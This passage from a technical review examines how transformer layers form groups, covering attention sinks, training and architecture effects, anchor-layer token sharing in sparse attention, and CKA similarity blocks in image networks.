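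Some models also form secondary sinks, which appear later and attract less attention. Wong and colleagues fed 30 long reasoning texts to Qwen3-14B and found 7,662 of them, mostly on line breaks, spaces and digits. About 88 per cent formed at layers 8 and 9. The clustering shows no boundary near these layers, but it used short prompts, which may contain few secondary sinks, so long texts could give a different grouping.

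### Clustering again without the sink

The most direct test is to remove the first token from the attention profiles of Qwen3-14B, recompute the correlations and cluster the layers again. If the boundary after layer 6 disappears, the sink was responsible for it. Otherwise, the layers must also differ in how they attend to the rest of the text. The large group might also split into smaller ones that the shared sink had hidden. Mu and colleagues left out the first token in LLaMA3-8B and found that neighbouring layers remained similar. But they report only a typical value for neighbouring layers, so it is unclear whether the boundary after layer 1 remained.

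In Qwen3-14B, removing one token should eliminate the main sink, since Wong and colleagues found exactly one per text. Researchers would also have to remove any secondary sinks. As a control, they could remove an ordinary token instead. If the profiles that Sorokoletova and colleagues clustered already left out the first token, the sink is a much less likely explanation for the boundary.

After removing the first token, researchers can also rescale each head's remaining weights to sum to 1 before pooling. If a head puts 0.98 of its attention on the first token, rescaling multiplies its other weights by 50, so a head that is almost inactive counts as much as an active one. Without rescaling, the maximum over heads mainly reflects the heads that have no sink. If a boundary disappears both with and without rescaling, that would be strong evidence that the sink produced it.

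Researchers could also repeat the LLaMA3-8B experiment in Qwen3-14B by removing what the feed-forward step of layer 6 adds to the first token's vector, then clustering the layers. This would test the cause directly, but it might disrupt the model so much that its attention patterns could no longer be compared with the originals.

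## Groupings when the training, the architecture or the prompt changes

The best way to find out what sets a stage boundary would be to change the training, the architecture or the prompt one at a time and recompute the layer similarity matrix after each change. Few studies of attention have done this, but several have recorded where the attention sink begins. In Qwen3-14B and two Llama models, the long group of similar layers starts right after the massive activation behind the sink appears. The onset of the sink can therefore roughly indicate where that group starts, but not where the other boundaries are.

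### The first 1,000 steps of training

A model's architecture is fixed before training starts, so a boundary that comes from the architecture alone should exist from the first step. To check this, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran one GSM8K problem through Pythia's published training checkpoints from steps 1, 1,000 and 2,000 and from six later steps, the last being 143,000.

In the Pythia models with 410 million and 6.9 billion parameters, massive activations, attention sinks and compressed token vectors all appeared around step 1,000, less than 1 per cent of the way through training, and then persisted. None of them was present at step 1, so the architecture cannot produce them without training. The researchers examined no checkpoints between steps 1 and 1,000, so the three could have appeared hundreds of steps apart.

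This result weakens another claim in the same study. In Pythia 410M, the massive activation always emerges at layer 5, whatever the text, and the researchers take this as a sign of "an architectural rather than input-dependent mechanism". But the trained weights also stay the same from one text to the next, so they could explain the fixed layer too. The comparison of verse and prose in Qwen3-14B has the same problem.

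### Post-training and model size

Wong and colleagues fed the same 500 long reasoning texts to dozens of models, including many pairs made up of a model and a further-trained version of it. They looked for tokens whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the first token's vector. They counted the later, weaker secondary sinks as well as the main sink.

| Model | Main sink forms at layer | Most secondary sinks form at layers | Secondary sinks in 500 texts |
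|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 6 | 8 and 9 | 36,533 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6 | 8 and 9 | 37,349 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5 | 22 | 258 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 4 | 22 | 214 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 5 | 38 | 497 |
| QwQ-32B | 1 | 38 | 116 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3 | 11 and 12 | 64 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 3 | 11 and 12 | 149,922 |

Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, usually doesn't change which layer the main sink is in. Outside the mathematics models, the tables contain 14 pairs of a base model and its standard post-trained version from the same developer, and in each pair both models have the main sink in the same layer. If the sink sets the boundary after layer 6 in Qwen3-14B, that boundary probably formed during pretraining.

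DeepSeek made its 14-billion-parameter model by training Qwen2.5-14B on texts from its much larger model R1. The main sink forms one layer earlier in the DeepSeek model than in Qwen2.5-14B, but this is weak evidence of a real shift. The DeepSeek model had three main sinks per text instead of one, and two of them were on chat-format tokens, so its inputs began differently. Two studies of Qwen2.5-14B itself also disagree by one layer about where the main sink forms.

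In QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba built from Qwen2.5-32B, the main attention sink forms at layer 1 instead of layer 5. Both models still have one main sink per text, and their secondary sinks form mostly at layer 38. If the boundary follows the main sink, the long group of similar layers should begin about four layers earlier in QwQ-32B. Comparing the two models' layer similarity matrices would be a good test of this prediction.

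The mathematics models differ most in the number of secondary sinks. Qwen2.5-7B has about one for every eight texts, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Alibaba trained further on mathematics, has about 300 per text. Wong and colleagues suggest that secondary sinks support reasoning. The mathematics model also has a smaller rotary base, 10,000 rather than 1,000,000. This constant controls how fast queries and keys rotate with a token's position. Earlier work that Wong and colleagues cite links a larger base to more additional sinks, so the smaller base should have lowered the count.

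Text length is another possible cause. Some reasoning texts have more than 9,000 tokens, and Alibaba designed Qwen2.5-Math-7B for at most 4,096. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the same rotary base but for much longer texts, and DeepSeek's model has 5,807 secondary sinks. This is consistent with excessive length causing many of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 149,922 secondary sinks, but training on R1's texts could also have reduced the number in some other way.

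Wong and colleagues counted 300 extra sinks per text in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of them forming at layers 11 and 12. This might mean the model has a second boundary near the middle of its 28 layers, but they did not compare the attention patterns of whole layers, so their counts cannot show whether it does.

The layer where the main sink forms also varies with model size. It is layer 2 in the two smallest Qwen3 models and layer 6 in the other four, even though those four range from 36 to 64 layers. Layer 6 is about 17 per cent of the way up the 4-billion-parameter model but only 9 per cent up the 32-billion-parameter one. Dividing every model into equal quarters would therefore put the onset at different places within the first quarter. The models also differ in width and training, so the number of layers may not explain the change from layer 2 to layer 6.

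### Groups that form during fine-tuning

Other evidence about training comes from the vectors inside a model. Gao, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Sub-networks in Neural Networks via Functionally Similar Representations*, compared layers by Gromov-Wasserstein distance. For two layers and a set of inputs, it is based on

min over π of Σ (D₁(i, k) − D₂(j, l))² πᵢⱼ πₖₗ

Here D₁(i, k) is the distance between the vectors of inputs i and k in the first layer, D₂(j, l) is the distance between the vectors of inputs j and l in the second, and πᵢⱼ is how strongly the method matches input i with input j. The distance between the two layers is small if some matching makes the two sets of distances agree. The method also works for layers whose vectors have different numbers of dimensions.

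The smaller BERT showed no large differences between layers before fine-tuning. After it was fine-tuned to classify Yelp reviews as positive or negative, an automatic clustering method found two groups, layers 0 to 7 and layers 8 to 11. The last layer began to differ from the others by step 300, and the three below it followed at around steps 3,000 and 15,000. On sentences from film reviews, the first large differences came at layers 9 and 10. The architecture stayed the same, so the fine-tuning must have created the groups. The choice of data seems to have moved the boundary by a layer or two.

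Gao and colleagues also trained small three-layer transformers on a chain of three sums:

c₁ = (a + b) mod 59, c₂ = (c₁ + b) mod 31, c = (c₂ + b) mod 17

"Mod 59" means the remainder after division by 59. For a = 50 and b = 20, the results are 11, 0 and 3. The researchers trained one model one layer at a time, so that each layer learned one of the sums, and trained another all at once on the final answer. Both models reached 100 per cent accuracy. They then compared 93 internal vectors from each model.

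In the model trained layer by layer, these vectors fell into roughly three groups, which Gao and colleagues connect to the three sums. In the other model, all the vectors from about number 64 onwards, nearly the whole last layer, were alike. The two models had the same architecture and task, so the training strategy changed the groups. The connection to the three sums is less convincing, because one of the three groups includes vectors from all three layers.

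The measure can miss changes in which reviews are closest to each other. Suppose review A is at distance 1 from B and 2 from C in one layer, but at distance 2 from B and 1 from C in the next, while B and C stay at distance 2 from each other. The Gromov-Wasserstein distance between the layers is 0, because matching B with C makes all the distances agree. But A's nearest neighbour has changed from B to C, which may be what the second layer contributed. This probably does not undermine the BERT result, since CKA, which keeps track of each input, produced similar blocks on the Yelp reviews.

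### Moving the full-attention layers

Architecture has a clearer effect in hybrid models, which combine ordinary full attention with linear attention. A linear-attention layer keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far and updates it with each token, instead of comparing each token with every earlier one. This saves computation on long texts.

Su, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, trained 24-layer hybrids that differed only in whether their single full-attention layer was early, in the middle or late in the stack. Massive activations always peaked immediately before that layer, which is strong evidence that the architecture can determine their position. The peak still needed training to develop, and it grew more pronounced as training went on.

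The researchers found the same alignment in ten published hybrids, covering five kinds of linear attention at two sizes each. In these models, one layer in every 12 uses full attention. Across 500 texts, including prose, code and mathematics, the highest activation in each run of linear-attention layers came just before the next full-attention layer at least 99.4 per cent of the time.

Activation between the peaks rises as full attention becomes more common. In one type of hybrid with 1.3 billion parameters, the researchers found that the average activation in the linear layers between two peaks was 18 per cent of the lower peak with full attention in one layer out of 12, 27 per cent with one in six, and 78 per cent with one in three. With full attention in every layer, the peaks merge into the long plateau of a standard transformer. This could help explain why standard models have one long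 stretch of similar layers above the onset.

These figures, however, describe the size of activations. Linear attention doesn't produce non-negative weights that sum to 1, so a layer similarity matrix based on such weights could include only the full-attention layers.

Qwen3.6-27B, a hybrid model from Alibaba, has 64 layers, of which 16 have full attention (every fourth layer from 3 to 63). Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, looked for the layer where its attention sink begins. They counted a layer as having a sink if at least half of its heads gave the first token more than 0.3 of their attention, averaged over the later tokens of the text.

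| Length of text in tokens | Average starts at token | Texts with a sink in any layer | First layer with a sink (number of texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 45 of 50 | 15 (41), 47 (2), 55 (1), 59 (1) |
| 256 | 16 | 27 of 50 | 15 (11), 47 (6), 55 (5), 59 (5) |
| 256 | 64 | 17 of 45 | 47 (2), 55 (5), 59 (10) |

Within a single text, the sink also appeared at some layers and disappeared at later ones. Of the 27 longer texts in the second row, only five still had a sink at the next full-attention layer. Eleven of the 50 texts had a sink at layer 15, none did at layer 19, eleven did at layer 47 and none did at layer 51. Qwen3.6-27B therefore has no single onset layer. The fixed cutoff may exaggerate these changes, since a layer counts as having no sink even when 49 per cent of its heads have one.

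Text length has an effect partly because it changes which tokens enter the average. When Yang and Song left out tokens 16 to 63, no text had a sink at layer 15. The sink there apparently depends on tokens near the beginning, and averaging over a longer text dilutes their contribution.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS models alternate layers that use full attention with layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens. Once the first token is outside the window, a windowed layer gives it a weight of 0. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the strength of the attention sink rises and falls from one layer to the next in these models. On long texts, clustering could therefore group layers that aren't adjacent, as in other models with alternating layer types. On a text shorter than the window, every layer can attend to the first token, so clustering might produce different groups for the same model.

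### Designs that weaken the sink

Some designs largely remove the sink without changing which tokens a layer can reach. *Attention Projection Mixing with Exogenous Anchors* (Su, 2026) compares models of about 450 million parameters trained with the same data and settings but different attention steps. Averaged over layers, the first token received 25.8 per cent of the attention in the standard version and 0.9 per cent with gated attention. A gate multiplies a head's output by learned numbers between 0 and 1, so it can switch the head off without the head sending its attention to the first token.

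In another version, every layer mixes its own queries, keys, values and gates with an extra set computed from the input tokens. The first token received 0.8 per cent of the attention in this model. The study also reports that refinement, the last of the three proposed phases, covers about two thirds of this model's layers, compared with one third in the standard model.

The second comparison is hard to interpret because it places the start of refinement where the average similarity between token vectors reaches a low point, while Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues define the phase by the lengths of the vectors and the return of local attention. The low point may not mark the same change in a model that has almost no sink. The drop in attention to the first token is much clearer and suggests that a model with gates might lack the boundary that a sink produces, but the study has no layer similarity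 matrices that could confirm this.

In the hybrid models that Su, Sun and colleagues trained, adding gates to the full-attention layers greatly reduced the massive activations but did not remove the underlying pattern, as a small peak remained just before full attention.

### Prompts with strong and weak sinks

The input text can change how strong an attention sink is without changing the layer where it starts. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 20,000 educational web texts through Pythia 410M and compared the texts that produced the strongest sinks with those that produced the weakest. Attention in the lowest layers was equally spread out in both groups, but attention to the first token differed in the middle and upper layers. Bloom 1.7B and Qwen2-7B showed the same pattern. These groups are the two extremes, so sink strength will differ less between typical texts.

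A change in the strength of the attention sink can make a boundary more or less visible even if the sink begins at the same layer. Suppose the first token receives 0.1 of the attention in the layer before the sink begins. If it receives 0.8 in the next layer, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two layers is at least 0.28. If it receives only 0.3, the minimum is 0.03, which other differences between layers could easily exceed. A clustering algorithm might then draw its boundary elsewhere.

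In some models, the layer where the attention sink begins depends on the text. When Yang and Song gave Qwen3-8B 50 texts of 64 tokens each, the sink began at layer 3 in 10 texts and at layer 7 in the other 40. Equal attention to every token would not produce these early sinks even in such short texts, since the first token would get only about 0.03 of the attention, a tenth of the cutoff. In a larger sample of 500 texts of the same length, 44 had a sink before layer 7. With 256 tokens, the sink began at layer 7 in 499 of 500 texts.

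These early sinks also show that a massive activation isn't necessary for the first sink to appear in Qwen3-8B. In all 50 texts of the first sample, the largest activations jumped at layer 6, but ten of the texts already had a sink at layer 3. The jump is still consistent with the usual sink onset at layer 7.

The layer where attention sinks begin varies much more in GLM-Z1-32B, a model from Zhipu AI. Yang and Song gave it 500 texts of 256 tokens each and looked for sinks that lasted at least two layers. The sinks began at layer 6 or 7 in 360 of the texts, at layer 11 or 12 in 69, and at layer 16 in 71.

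Averaging over texts can hide this kind of variation. Suppose two layers have a correlation of 0.9 in the 20 per cent of texts where both have a sink, and 0.2 in the rest, where only the upper layer has one. The average is 0.34, so a clustering algorithm would probably separate the two layers even though they belong together in a fifth of the texts. Sorokoletova and colleagues averaged correlations over short prompts. If Qwen3-14B behaves like Qwen3-8B, a few of those prompts could have had an earlier boundary.

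Yang and Song found that, at a layer where no text had a sink yet, how the token vectors spread over different directions helped predict which texts would develop one within the next two or three layers. The prediction was much weaker on 372 new texts for Qwen3-8B. Their experiments on other models are better evidence of a causal link. In GPT-OSS-20B, they altered this spread after one layer, changing the vectors by 2.5 per cent of their overall size. Reversing the direction of the change shifted the strength of later sinks by 0.056 on average, with the same sign in all 30 texts tested.

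### Untrained networks and different random seeds

The early Pythia checkpoints show that an untrained network has no sink, but its layer similarity matrix might still contain large groups. *Part 1* of a LessWrong series on how tokens cluster inside transformers compares trained models with copies that have random weights, measuring the share of token pairs whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.9. In an untrained ALBERT, a variant of BERT that reuses one set of weights in every layer, this share reached 100 per cent by about layer 3 on every text. In an untrained GPT-2 Large it levelled off at about 75 per cent, while in the trained GPT-2 Large it stayed below about 16 per cent.

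If all tokens have nearly the same vector, a head can barely distinguish them and gives them nearly equal weights. Every layer above the point of collapse would therefore have almost the same attention pattern. In a left-to-right model, the profile can be uneven even when the weights are equal, because more tokens can attend to the earlier ones. With four tokens and equal weights, the average shares of attention received are 0.52, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.06, from first token to last. Any two layers with this profile have a correlation of 1, even if the model is untrained.

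Mu and colleagues, Liao and Vargas, Rajabzadeh and colleagues, and Sorokoletova and colleagues do not report layer similarity matrices for an untrained network, which could have served as a baseline. They also do not report them for copies of a model trained from different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the data. The closest control for attention comes from Bhojanapalli and colleagues, who found that the layers of a BERT trained on random data were less similar than those of one trained on Wikipedia.

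In a study of internal vectors, Gao and colleagues found no clear groups in an older, non-transformer image network before training, but three or four after. They also fine-tuned BERT on Yelp reviews with three seeds, and the general blocks of layers stayed much the same. This makes the BERT groups more credible as a product of fine-tuning, but all three runs started from the same pretrained model, so they do not show whether different pretraining seeds would change the groups.

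To test whether the random seed affects where attention boundaries fall, one could pretrain several copies of a small model on the same data with different seeds and cluster the layers of each by their attention patterns. If a boundary appeared at the same layer in every copy, the architecture and the data would be enough to fix its position. If it moved, its exact layer would depend partly on the seed.

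## Layers that can reuse an earlier layer's choice of tokens

Sparse attention offers a practical test of layer groups. A layer with sparse attention uses only the k tokens that matter most to it (its top k), which saves time on long texts. Finding those tokens takes a lot of computation because the layer has to score the whole text first, so engineers let some layers reuse the tokens that an earlier layer picked. If a layer works about as well with the earlier layer's tokens as with its own, the two layers can share a group.

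The borrowing layer still computes its own attention weights over the borrowed tokens, so the two layers don't need to be as similar as they would if they shared whole attention matrices. Tan and colleagues describe an early version, TidalDecode, in which a few layers with full attention pick tokens for the layers between them. Several later methods also search for the best layers to pick tokens, and their results divide the stack into groups.

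### How much attention the borrowed tokens cover

Deshmukh and colleagues, who published Kascade in December 2025, call the layers that pick tokens anchor layers. To estimate how well layer b could manage with the tokens of an earlier layer a, they average each layer's attention over its heads and compute a coverage score:

S(a, b) = (layer b's attention to layer a's top k) / (layer b's attention to its own top k)

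Suppose k is 3 and layer b's three highest weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.8. Layer a selects the tokens with the first two weights, plus a token whose weight in layer b is only 0.05. The score is 0.75/0.8, or about 0.94, although one of the three tokens is different.

The researchers scored pairs of layers in Llama-3.1-8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The texts averaged about 2,300 tokens, with k set to 256. Most pairs of nearby layers scored above 0.98. Layer 0 is an exception because its attention is much flatter, whereas 256 tokens capture 95 per cent of the attention in almost all other layers and heads. Kascade therefore keeps full attention in layer 0, which also serves as the first anchor.

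Attention sinks raise the scores, since nearly every layer selects them. If layer b gives 0.6 of its attention to the first token and 0.3 to the rest of its top k, any selection that includes the first token scores at least 0.67. Some heads need little beyond the sinks and the most recent tokens. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (Yang, Shang and colleagues, 2026) limited heads of Llama-3.1-8B to the first 128 and last 256 tokens of a 32,000-token text. For some heads this had little effect on the model's ability to find a hidden passkey, but for others it made retrieval collapse, and coverage is a demanding test only for these.

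### Placing the anchors

Suppose a model has four layers and can afford two anchors, one of which must be layer 0. Every layer scores 1 with itself, and the other scores are S(0,1) = 0.9, S(0,2) = 0.6, S(0,3) = 0.5, S(1,2) = 0.7, S(1,3) = 0.6 and S(2,3) = 0.95. Each layer borrows from the nearest anchor below it:

| Anchors | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
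| 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 3.3 |
| 0 and 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 3.85 |
| 0 and 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | 3.5 |

The best second anchor is layer 2, which gives the groups {0,1} and {2,3}.

With 32 layers and five anchors there are 31,465 possible choices, but Kascade doesn't have to go through them one by one. It uses dynamic programming, which builds the best solution for a tall stack from the best solutions for shorter ones. If V(m, j) is the highest total for the layers below layer j with m anchors, then

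V(m, j) = max over i of [V(m − 1, i) + S(i, i) + S(i, i + 1) + … + S(i, j − 1)]

Here i is the last anchor below layer j. The formula works because the layers from i upwards borrow only from i, so anchors below i don't affect their scores.

Unbroken runs of layers are not evidence of stages here, because the engineer sets the number of groups and the method only allows groups of consecutive layers. The total score also cannot be used to determine how many groups a model has, because the best total never falls when an anchor is added. Making the last layer of a group into an anchor raises that layer's score to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. In the example, adding a third anchor raises the total to 3.95 and splits {0,1} into {0} and {1}.

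To place the anchors, Kascade uses k = 64 and takes the lowest score of any token in a text instead of the mean. If 99 tokens score 0.99 and one scores 0.4, the mean is 0.98 but the minimum is 0.4. The high scores for Llama-3.1-8B are means, so they did not determine its anchors.

Next, Kascade multiplies each layer's scores by an importance weight,

w = 1 − cos(x, y)

where x is the input of the layer's attention step and y is the output. A layer whose attention hardly changes its input gets a low weight. The weights can move a boundary even when the similarities stay the same. If layers 0 to 3 in the example have weights of 1, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the totals become 1.93, 1.915 and 1.88. The second anchor moves to layer 1, and the groups become {0} and {1,2,3}.

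Llama-3.1-8B has eight sets of keys per layer, so an anchor picks eight sets of tokens. As a last adjustment, Kascade matches heads by similarity between the anchor and the layer that reuses its tokens. Deshmukh and colleagues call this matching critical for accuracy, but their results are mixed. On LongBench, a collection of long-text tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.0 with matched heads and 45.7 with one set of tokens for all heads. On AIME-24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, a related reasoning model scored 47.9 with matched heads and 41.3 with one common set.

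### The anchors in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B

Deshmukh and colleagues chose five anchors for each of two models, using MuSiQue:

| Model | Number of layers | Anchor layers | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 0, 2, 8, 13, 14 | 0–1, 2–7, 8–12, 13, 14–31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 0, 2, 7, 14, 23 | 0–1, 2–6, 7–13, 14–22, 23–35 |

Importance drops sharply in the higher layers of Llama-3.1-8B, so the algorithm gains little from placing anchors there. The group of 18 layers at the top of the model may therefore not be uniform.

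The boundary after layer 1 has some independent support in Llama-3.1-8B. Dai, Quan and Taha (2026), in *Position-Skipped Distillation of Sparse-Attention Indexers*, found that layers 0 and 1 need full attention on texts of 128,000 tokens, and that even choosing tokens by each layer's own attention weights was not good enough. The anchor at layer 14 also fits the finding by Mu and colleagues that layers 10 to 13 of the earlier LLaMA3-8B differ from the layers around them, but there is no anchor at layer 10 to match the group's lower edge.

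In Qwen3-8B, one anchor is layer 7, where the attention sink usually begins. This may be a coincidence, because placing the four free anchors at random would put one on layer 7 about 11 per cent of the time, and more often if anchors tend to fall in the lower half of the stack.

### Sharing 57 per cent of the tokens but 93 per cent of the attention

DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5 use DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which every layer has an indexer, a small module that scores the earlier tokens and picks the top 2,048. On very long texts, the indexers take up the largest share of the computation. In August 2026, Zan, Zhang and colleagues reported in *LongCat Sparse Attention* that neighbouring layers can share an indexer.

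They first examined a full-attention version of their model LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 28 attention steps that they count as layers. On 20 texts of 8,192 tokens, neighbouring layers shared 57.4 per cent of their top tokens. A layer that used its neighbour's tokens still kept 93.2 per cent of its attention, because the layers differed mostly on tokens with low weights.

Both figures need a baseline. If k was 2,048, as elsewhere in the study, two random selections would share about 29 per cent of their tokens, since the researchers looked only at the last 2,048 positions of each text. The baseline for attention is much higher. In the same model, the first tokens and a window of recent ones receive about 83 per cent of the attention, and a fixed rule could select these without using another layer's choice. Borrowing an earlier layer's choice captures 93 per cent, so it recovers only roughly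 10 of the remaining 17 percentage points.

Zan and colleagues then divided the stack into equal groups. They preferred a uniform design and needed groups of even size for technical reasons, so the boundaries don't reflect where attention changes. On a retrieval task with texts of 128,000 tokens, plain borrowing between pairs of layers gave 70 per cent accuracy. Training each indexer to serve both layers of its pair raised this to 96 per cent. Groups of four, trained the same way, gave 82 per cent.

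The model made errors on this task despite an average coverage of 93 per cent. That figure was measured on texts one-sixteenth as long, so coverage may have been lower on this task. Average coverage can also be high even when the one token that contains the answer is missed.

### Choosing layers by the damage to the model

*IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, March 2026) chooses which layers keep their indexers without using similarity scores. It starts with an indexer in every layer, tries removing each one in turn except layer 0's, and measures how well the model still predicts text. It then makes the removal that does the least harm and repeats the process. For the paper's 30-billion-parameter model, which has 47 layers, removing all but layer 0's indexer this way takes 1,081 trials. The first 20 or so removals did little harm, but those after the 35th did clear damage.

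The researchers had first tried a dynamic program much like Kascade's. It compared each layer's attention output with the output the layer would produce from borrowed tokens, and maximized the total cosine similarity. The table shows average scores on three tests with long texts:

| Layers that keep an indexer | Average score |
|---|---|
| All | 54.0 |
| Half, evenly spaced | 50.7 |
| Half, chosen by similarity | 49.8 |
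| Half, chosen by removing the least harmful indexers | 54.0 |

Choosing layers by similarity worked no better than spacing them evenly, so a division with the highest total similarity can be a poor guide to which layers can reuse an earlier layer's choice of tokens. This is not a direct test of Kascade, which uses coverage, importance weights and matched heads.

Bai and colleagues also measured how much the indexers' token selections overlapped. On texts of 200,000 tokens, neighbouring layers shared 70 to 100 per cent of their selected tokens, while random selections would share about 6 per cent on average across all positions. The table of overlaps shows blocks, including layers 3 to 5, 6 to 8, 17 to 30 and 31 to 36 in the paper's numbering, which may start at 0 or 1. These blocks are some of the better evidence for real groups, because overlap fell faster across their edges than inside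 them.

However, the blocks only partly match the groups that the search found. Bai and colleagues explain that overlap counts the tokens two layers share without showing which ones are missing, and a few missing tokens can matter a lot. They add that errors in low layers do more damage because they pass through all the layers above. The search may therefore keep a low layer's indexer because of the layer's position, even if its choice of tokens is not unusual.

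Retraining made the choice of layers almost irrelevant. The researchers trained each remaining indexer on the attention of all the layers it served:

loss = 1/(m + 1) × Σ KL(pⱼ ‖ q), with j running from 0 to m

Here q is the indexer's distribution over tokens, pⱼ is the attention of the j-th layer in the group, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a one-sided measure of how far q is from pⱼ. Only the term −Σ pⱼ log q depends on the indexer, and it is linear in pⱼ, so training on all the layers separately has the same effect as training on their average attention. After this training, a model with evenly spaced indexers in half its layers scored 51.6 on five long-text tests, compared with 50.6 for a model with indexers in the searched layers and 51.0 for a model with all its indexers.

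### How borrowed choices drift

*Prism Attention* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) studied how quickly a borrowed choice becomes outdated. It compared the top 128 tokens of layers up to seven apart in Qwen3-4B while the model answered mathematics and science questions. The overlap fell with distance, and it fell faster after about 8,000 tokens of text than after 1,000. Some of this difference is expected, because random selections of 128 tokens would share about 12 per cent at the shorter length and 2 per cent at the longer one.

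Most of the tokens that a later layer added were ones the earlier layer had ranked just below its cutoff, between places 129 and 512. Tian and colleagues therefore let the anchor pass on a longer list, from which each later layer picks its own tokens. They tested this on AIME25, another set of competition problems, with anchors in a quarter of the layers and 1,024 tokens per layer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers:

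| How the other layers get their tokens | Anchors not searched for | Anchors found by search |
|---|---|---|
| Borrow the anchor's 1,024 tokens | 50.1 | 59.2 |
| Pick 1,024 from the anchor's top 4,096 | 62.6 | 64.4 |

The model scored 63.3 with the same compressed keys when every layer made a fresh choice from the whole text. Picking from the longer list removed nearly all of the loss, even without a search for good anchors. *LatentIndex* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) likewise lets layers share stored data but pick their own tokens. On DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-5, this recovered up to 3.28 percentage points more of the attention than IndexCache.

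The number of layers that can form one group therefore depends on what they share. Layers that need separate groups when they reuse a choice of 1,024 tokens may fit into one group when they share 4,096 candidates, much as cutting a clustering tree higher up merges smaller groups.

### Do the anchors hold on other datasets?

Deshmukh and colleagues state that their choice of anchors was robust across datasets, but they give no figures. Their accuracy results offer indirect support. They reused the Llama-3.1-8B anchors, chosen on MuSiQue, in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of the model further trained in reasoning. It answered 47.9 per cent of AIME-24 correctly, compared with 50.4 per cent with full attention. The researchers ran 30 problems eight times each, so the difference is six answers out of 240. Qwen3-8B's score fell from 73.8 to 70.4 per cent. Anchors chosen on one kind of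 text evidently work on a very different kind, but choosing them on mathematics might have picked out other layers and worked better.

Bai and colleagues also report stable results across calibration sets but give no details. Tian and colleagues, who use the IndexCache search to place their anchors, repeated it on Qwen3-4B with five random samples of texts. Layers 0, 8, 13 and 35 were almost always anchors, and accuracy on AIME25 stayed between 63.9 and 64.7 per cent. But the samples apparently all came from one collection of mathematics problems, so this shows stability only within one kind of text. Their method also lets later layers correct the anchor's choice of tokens, which makes accuracy less sensitive to where the anchors are.

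The same researchers found that the amount of drift differed between mathematics, summarization, learning from examples and questions about several documents, but they did not report separate anchors for each task. Running the search on each kind of text and comparing the resulting layers would show directly whether the anchors depend on the task.

### Shared tokens and shared function

Two layers can select the same tokens and use them differently. Suppose a text has eight tokens and k is 4. One layer gives the first four tokens attention weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the other gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and neither attends to the rest. Coverage is 1, but the correlation between the layers is only 0.43. Even with identical attention weights, the layers would have different value vectors and feed-forward steps. High accuracy after borrowing therefore shows that a layer rarely needs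 tokens outside the borrowed set, but it doesn't show that the two layers perform the same computation.

The borrowed tokens carry useful information. Deshmukh and colleagues compared Kascade with a fixed rule that keeps the first four tokens and the most recent 30 per cent of the text. Both models scored 0 on AIME-24 under this rule, so Kascade's success can't be due to sinks and recent tokens alone. They did not compare their anchors with evenly spaced ones, so their accuracy figures support borrowing but don't show that the boundaries are in the right places.

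A drop in accuracy is also hard to interpret. It suggests that some layer lacked tokens it needed, but Zan and colleagues removed most of such a drop by training the indexers for their new role. A model can also be designed with the groups built in. *You Only Index Once* (2026) presents a model in which many layers read from one shared memory and use a single choice of tokens. Its loss stays within about 0.006 of that of the same model with full attention. The paper attributes the similarity between these layers partly to the data and partly to the shared memory, so in this case the architecture helps to create the group.

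## Groups of layers in image models

Researchers have also grouped the layers of image models, mostly by comparing the layers' internal vectors instead of their attention patterns. Some of the first clear groups appeared in convolutional networks, an older design that slides small filters over an image. A few unusual images produced those groups, so a block of similar layers in a similarity matrix is not necessarily a stage of processing.

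### Blocks that come from a few images

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2020) used CKA to compare the layers of ResNets, convolutional networks whose layers add to a running signal much as transformer layers do. Very deep or very wide networks had a long block of consecutive layers with very similar representations, while smaller ones did not. Whether a block appeared depended mostly on the network's size relative to its training data, and smaller networks developed blocks too when trained on only part of the data.

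The formula for linear CKA, the most common version, helps explain the blocks. It uses principal components, the directions along which a layer's responses to the inputs vary most:

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ · vⱼ)² / √(Σ λᵢ² · Σ μⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is the variance that component i explains in layer X, and uᵢ is a unit vector whose entries show how strongly each image expresses that component. For layer Y, μⱼ and vⱼ are the corresponding variance and vector. Because the formula multiplies the variances, large components count far more than small ones.

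Suppose two layers each have one component with half of the variance and 50 others with 1 per cent each. If the layers share only the large component, their CKA is 0.25/0.255, or 0.98, and removing that component reduces it to 0.

The ResNets with blocks resembled this example. Their first component explained most of the variance and stayed nearly the same throughout the block, and removing it almost erased the block. In networks without blocks, removing the first component changed little.

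In their 2022 follow-up, Nguyen and colleagues traced the first component to a small set of dominant images with unusually long vectors. An image whose vector is ten times as long as the others' contributes 100 times as much to the variance, so one such image in 100 contributes about as much as the other 99 together. Leaving out the most dominant tenth of the images removed the blocks, and in one training run leaving out the top 1 per cent was enough. The researchers also made plain images, each in the colour of a single background pixel from a dominant image, and these produced even larger activations than the originals.

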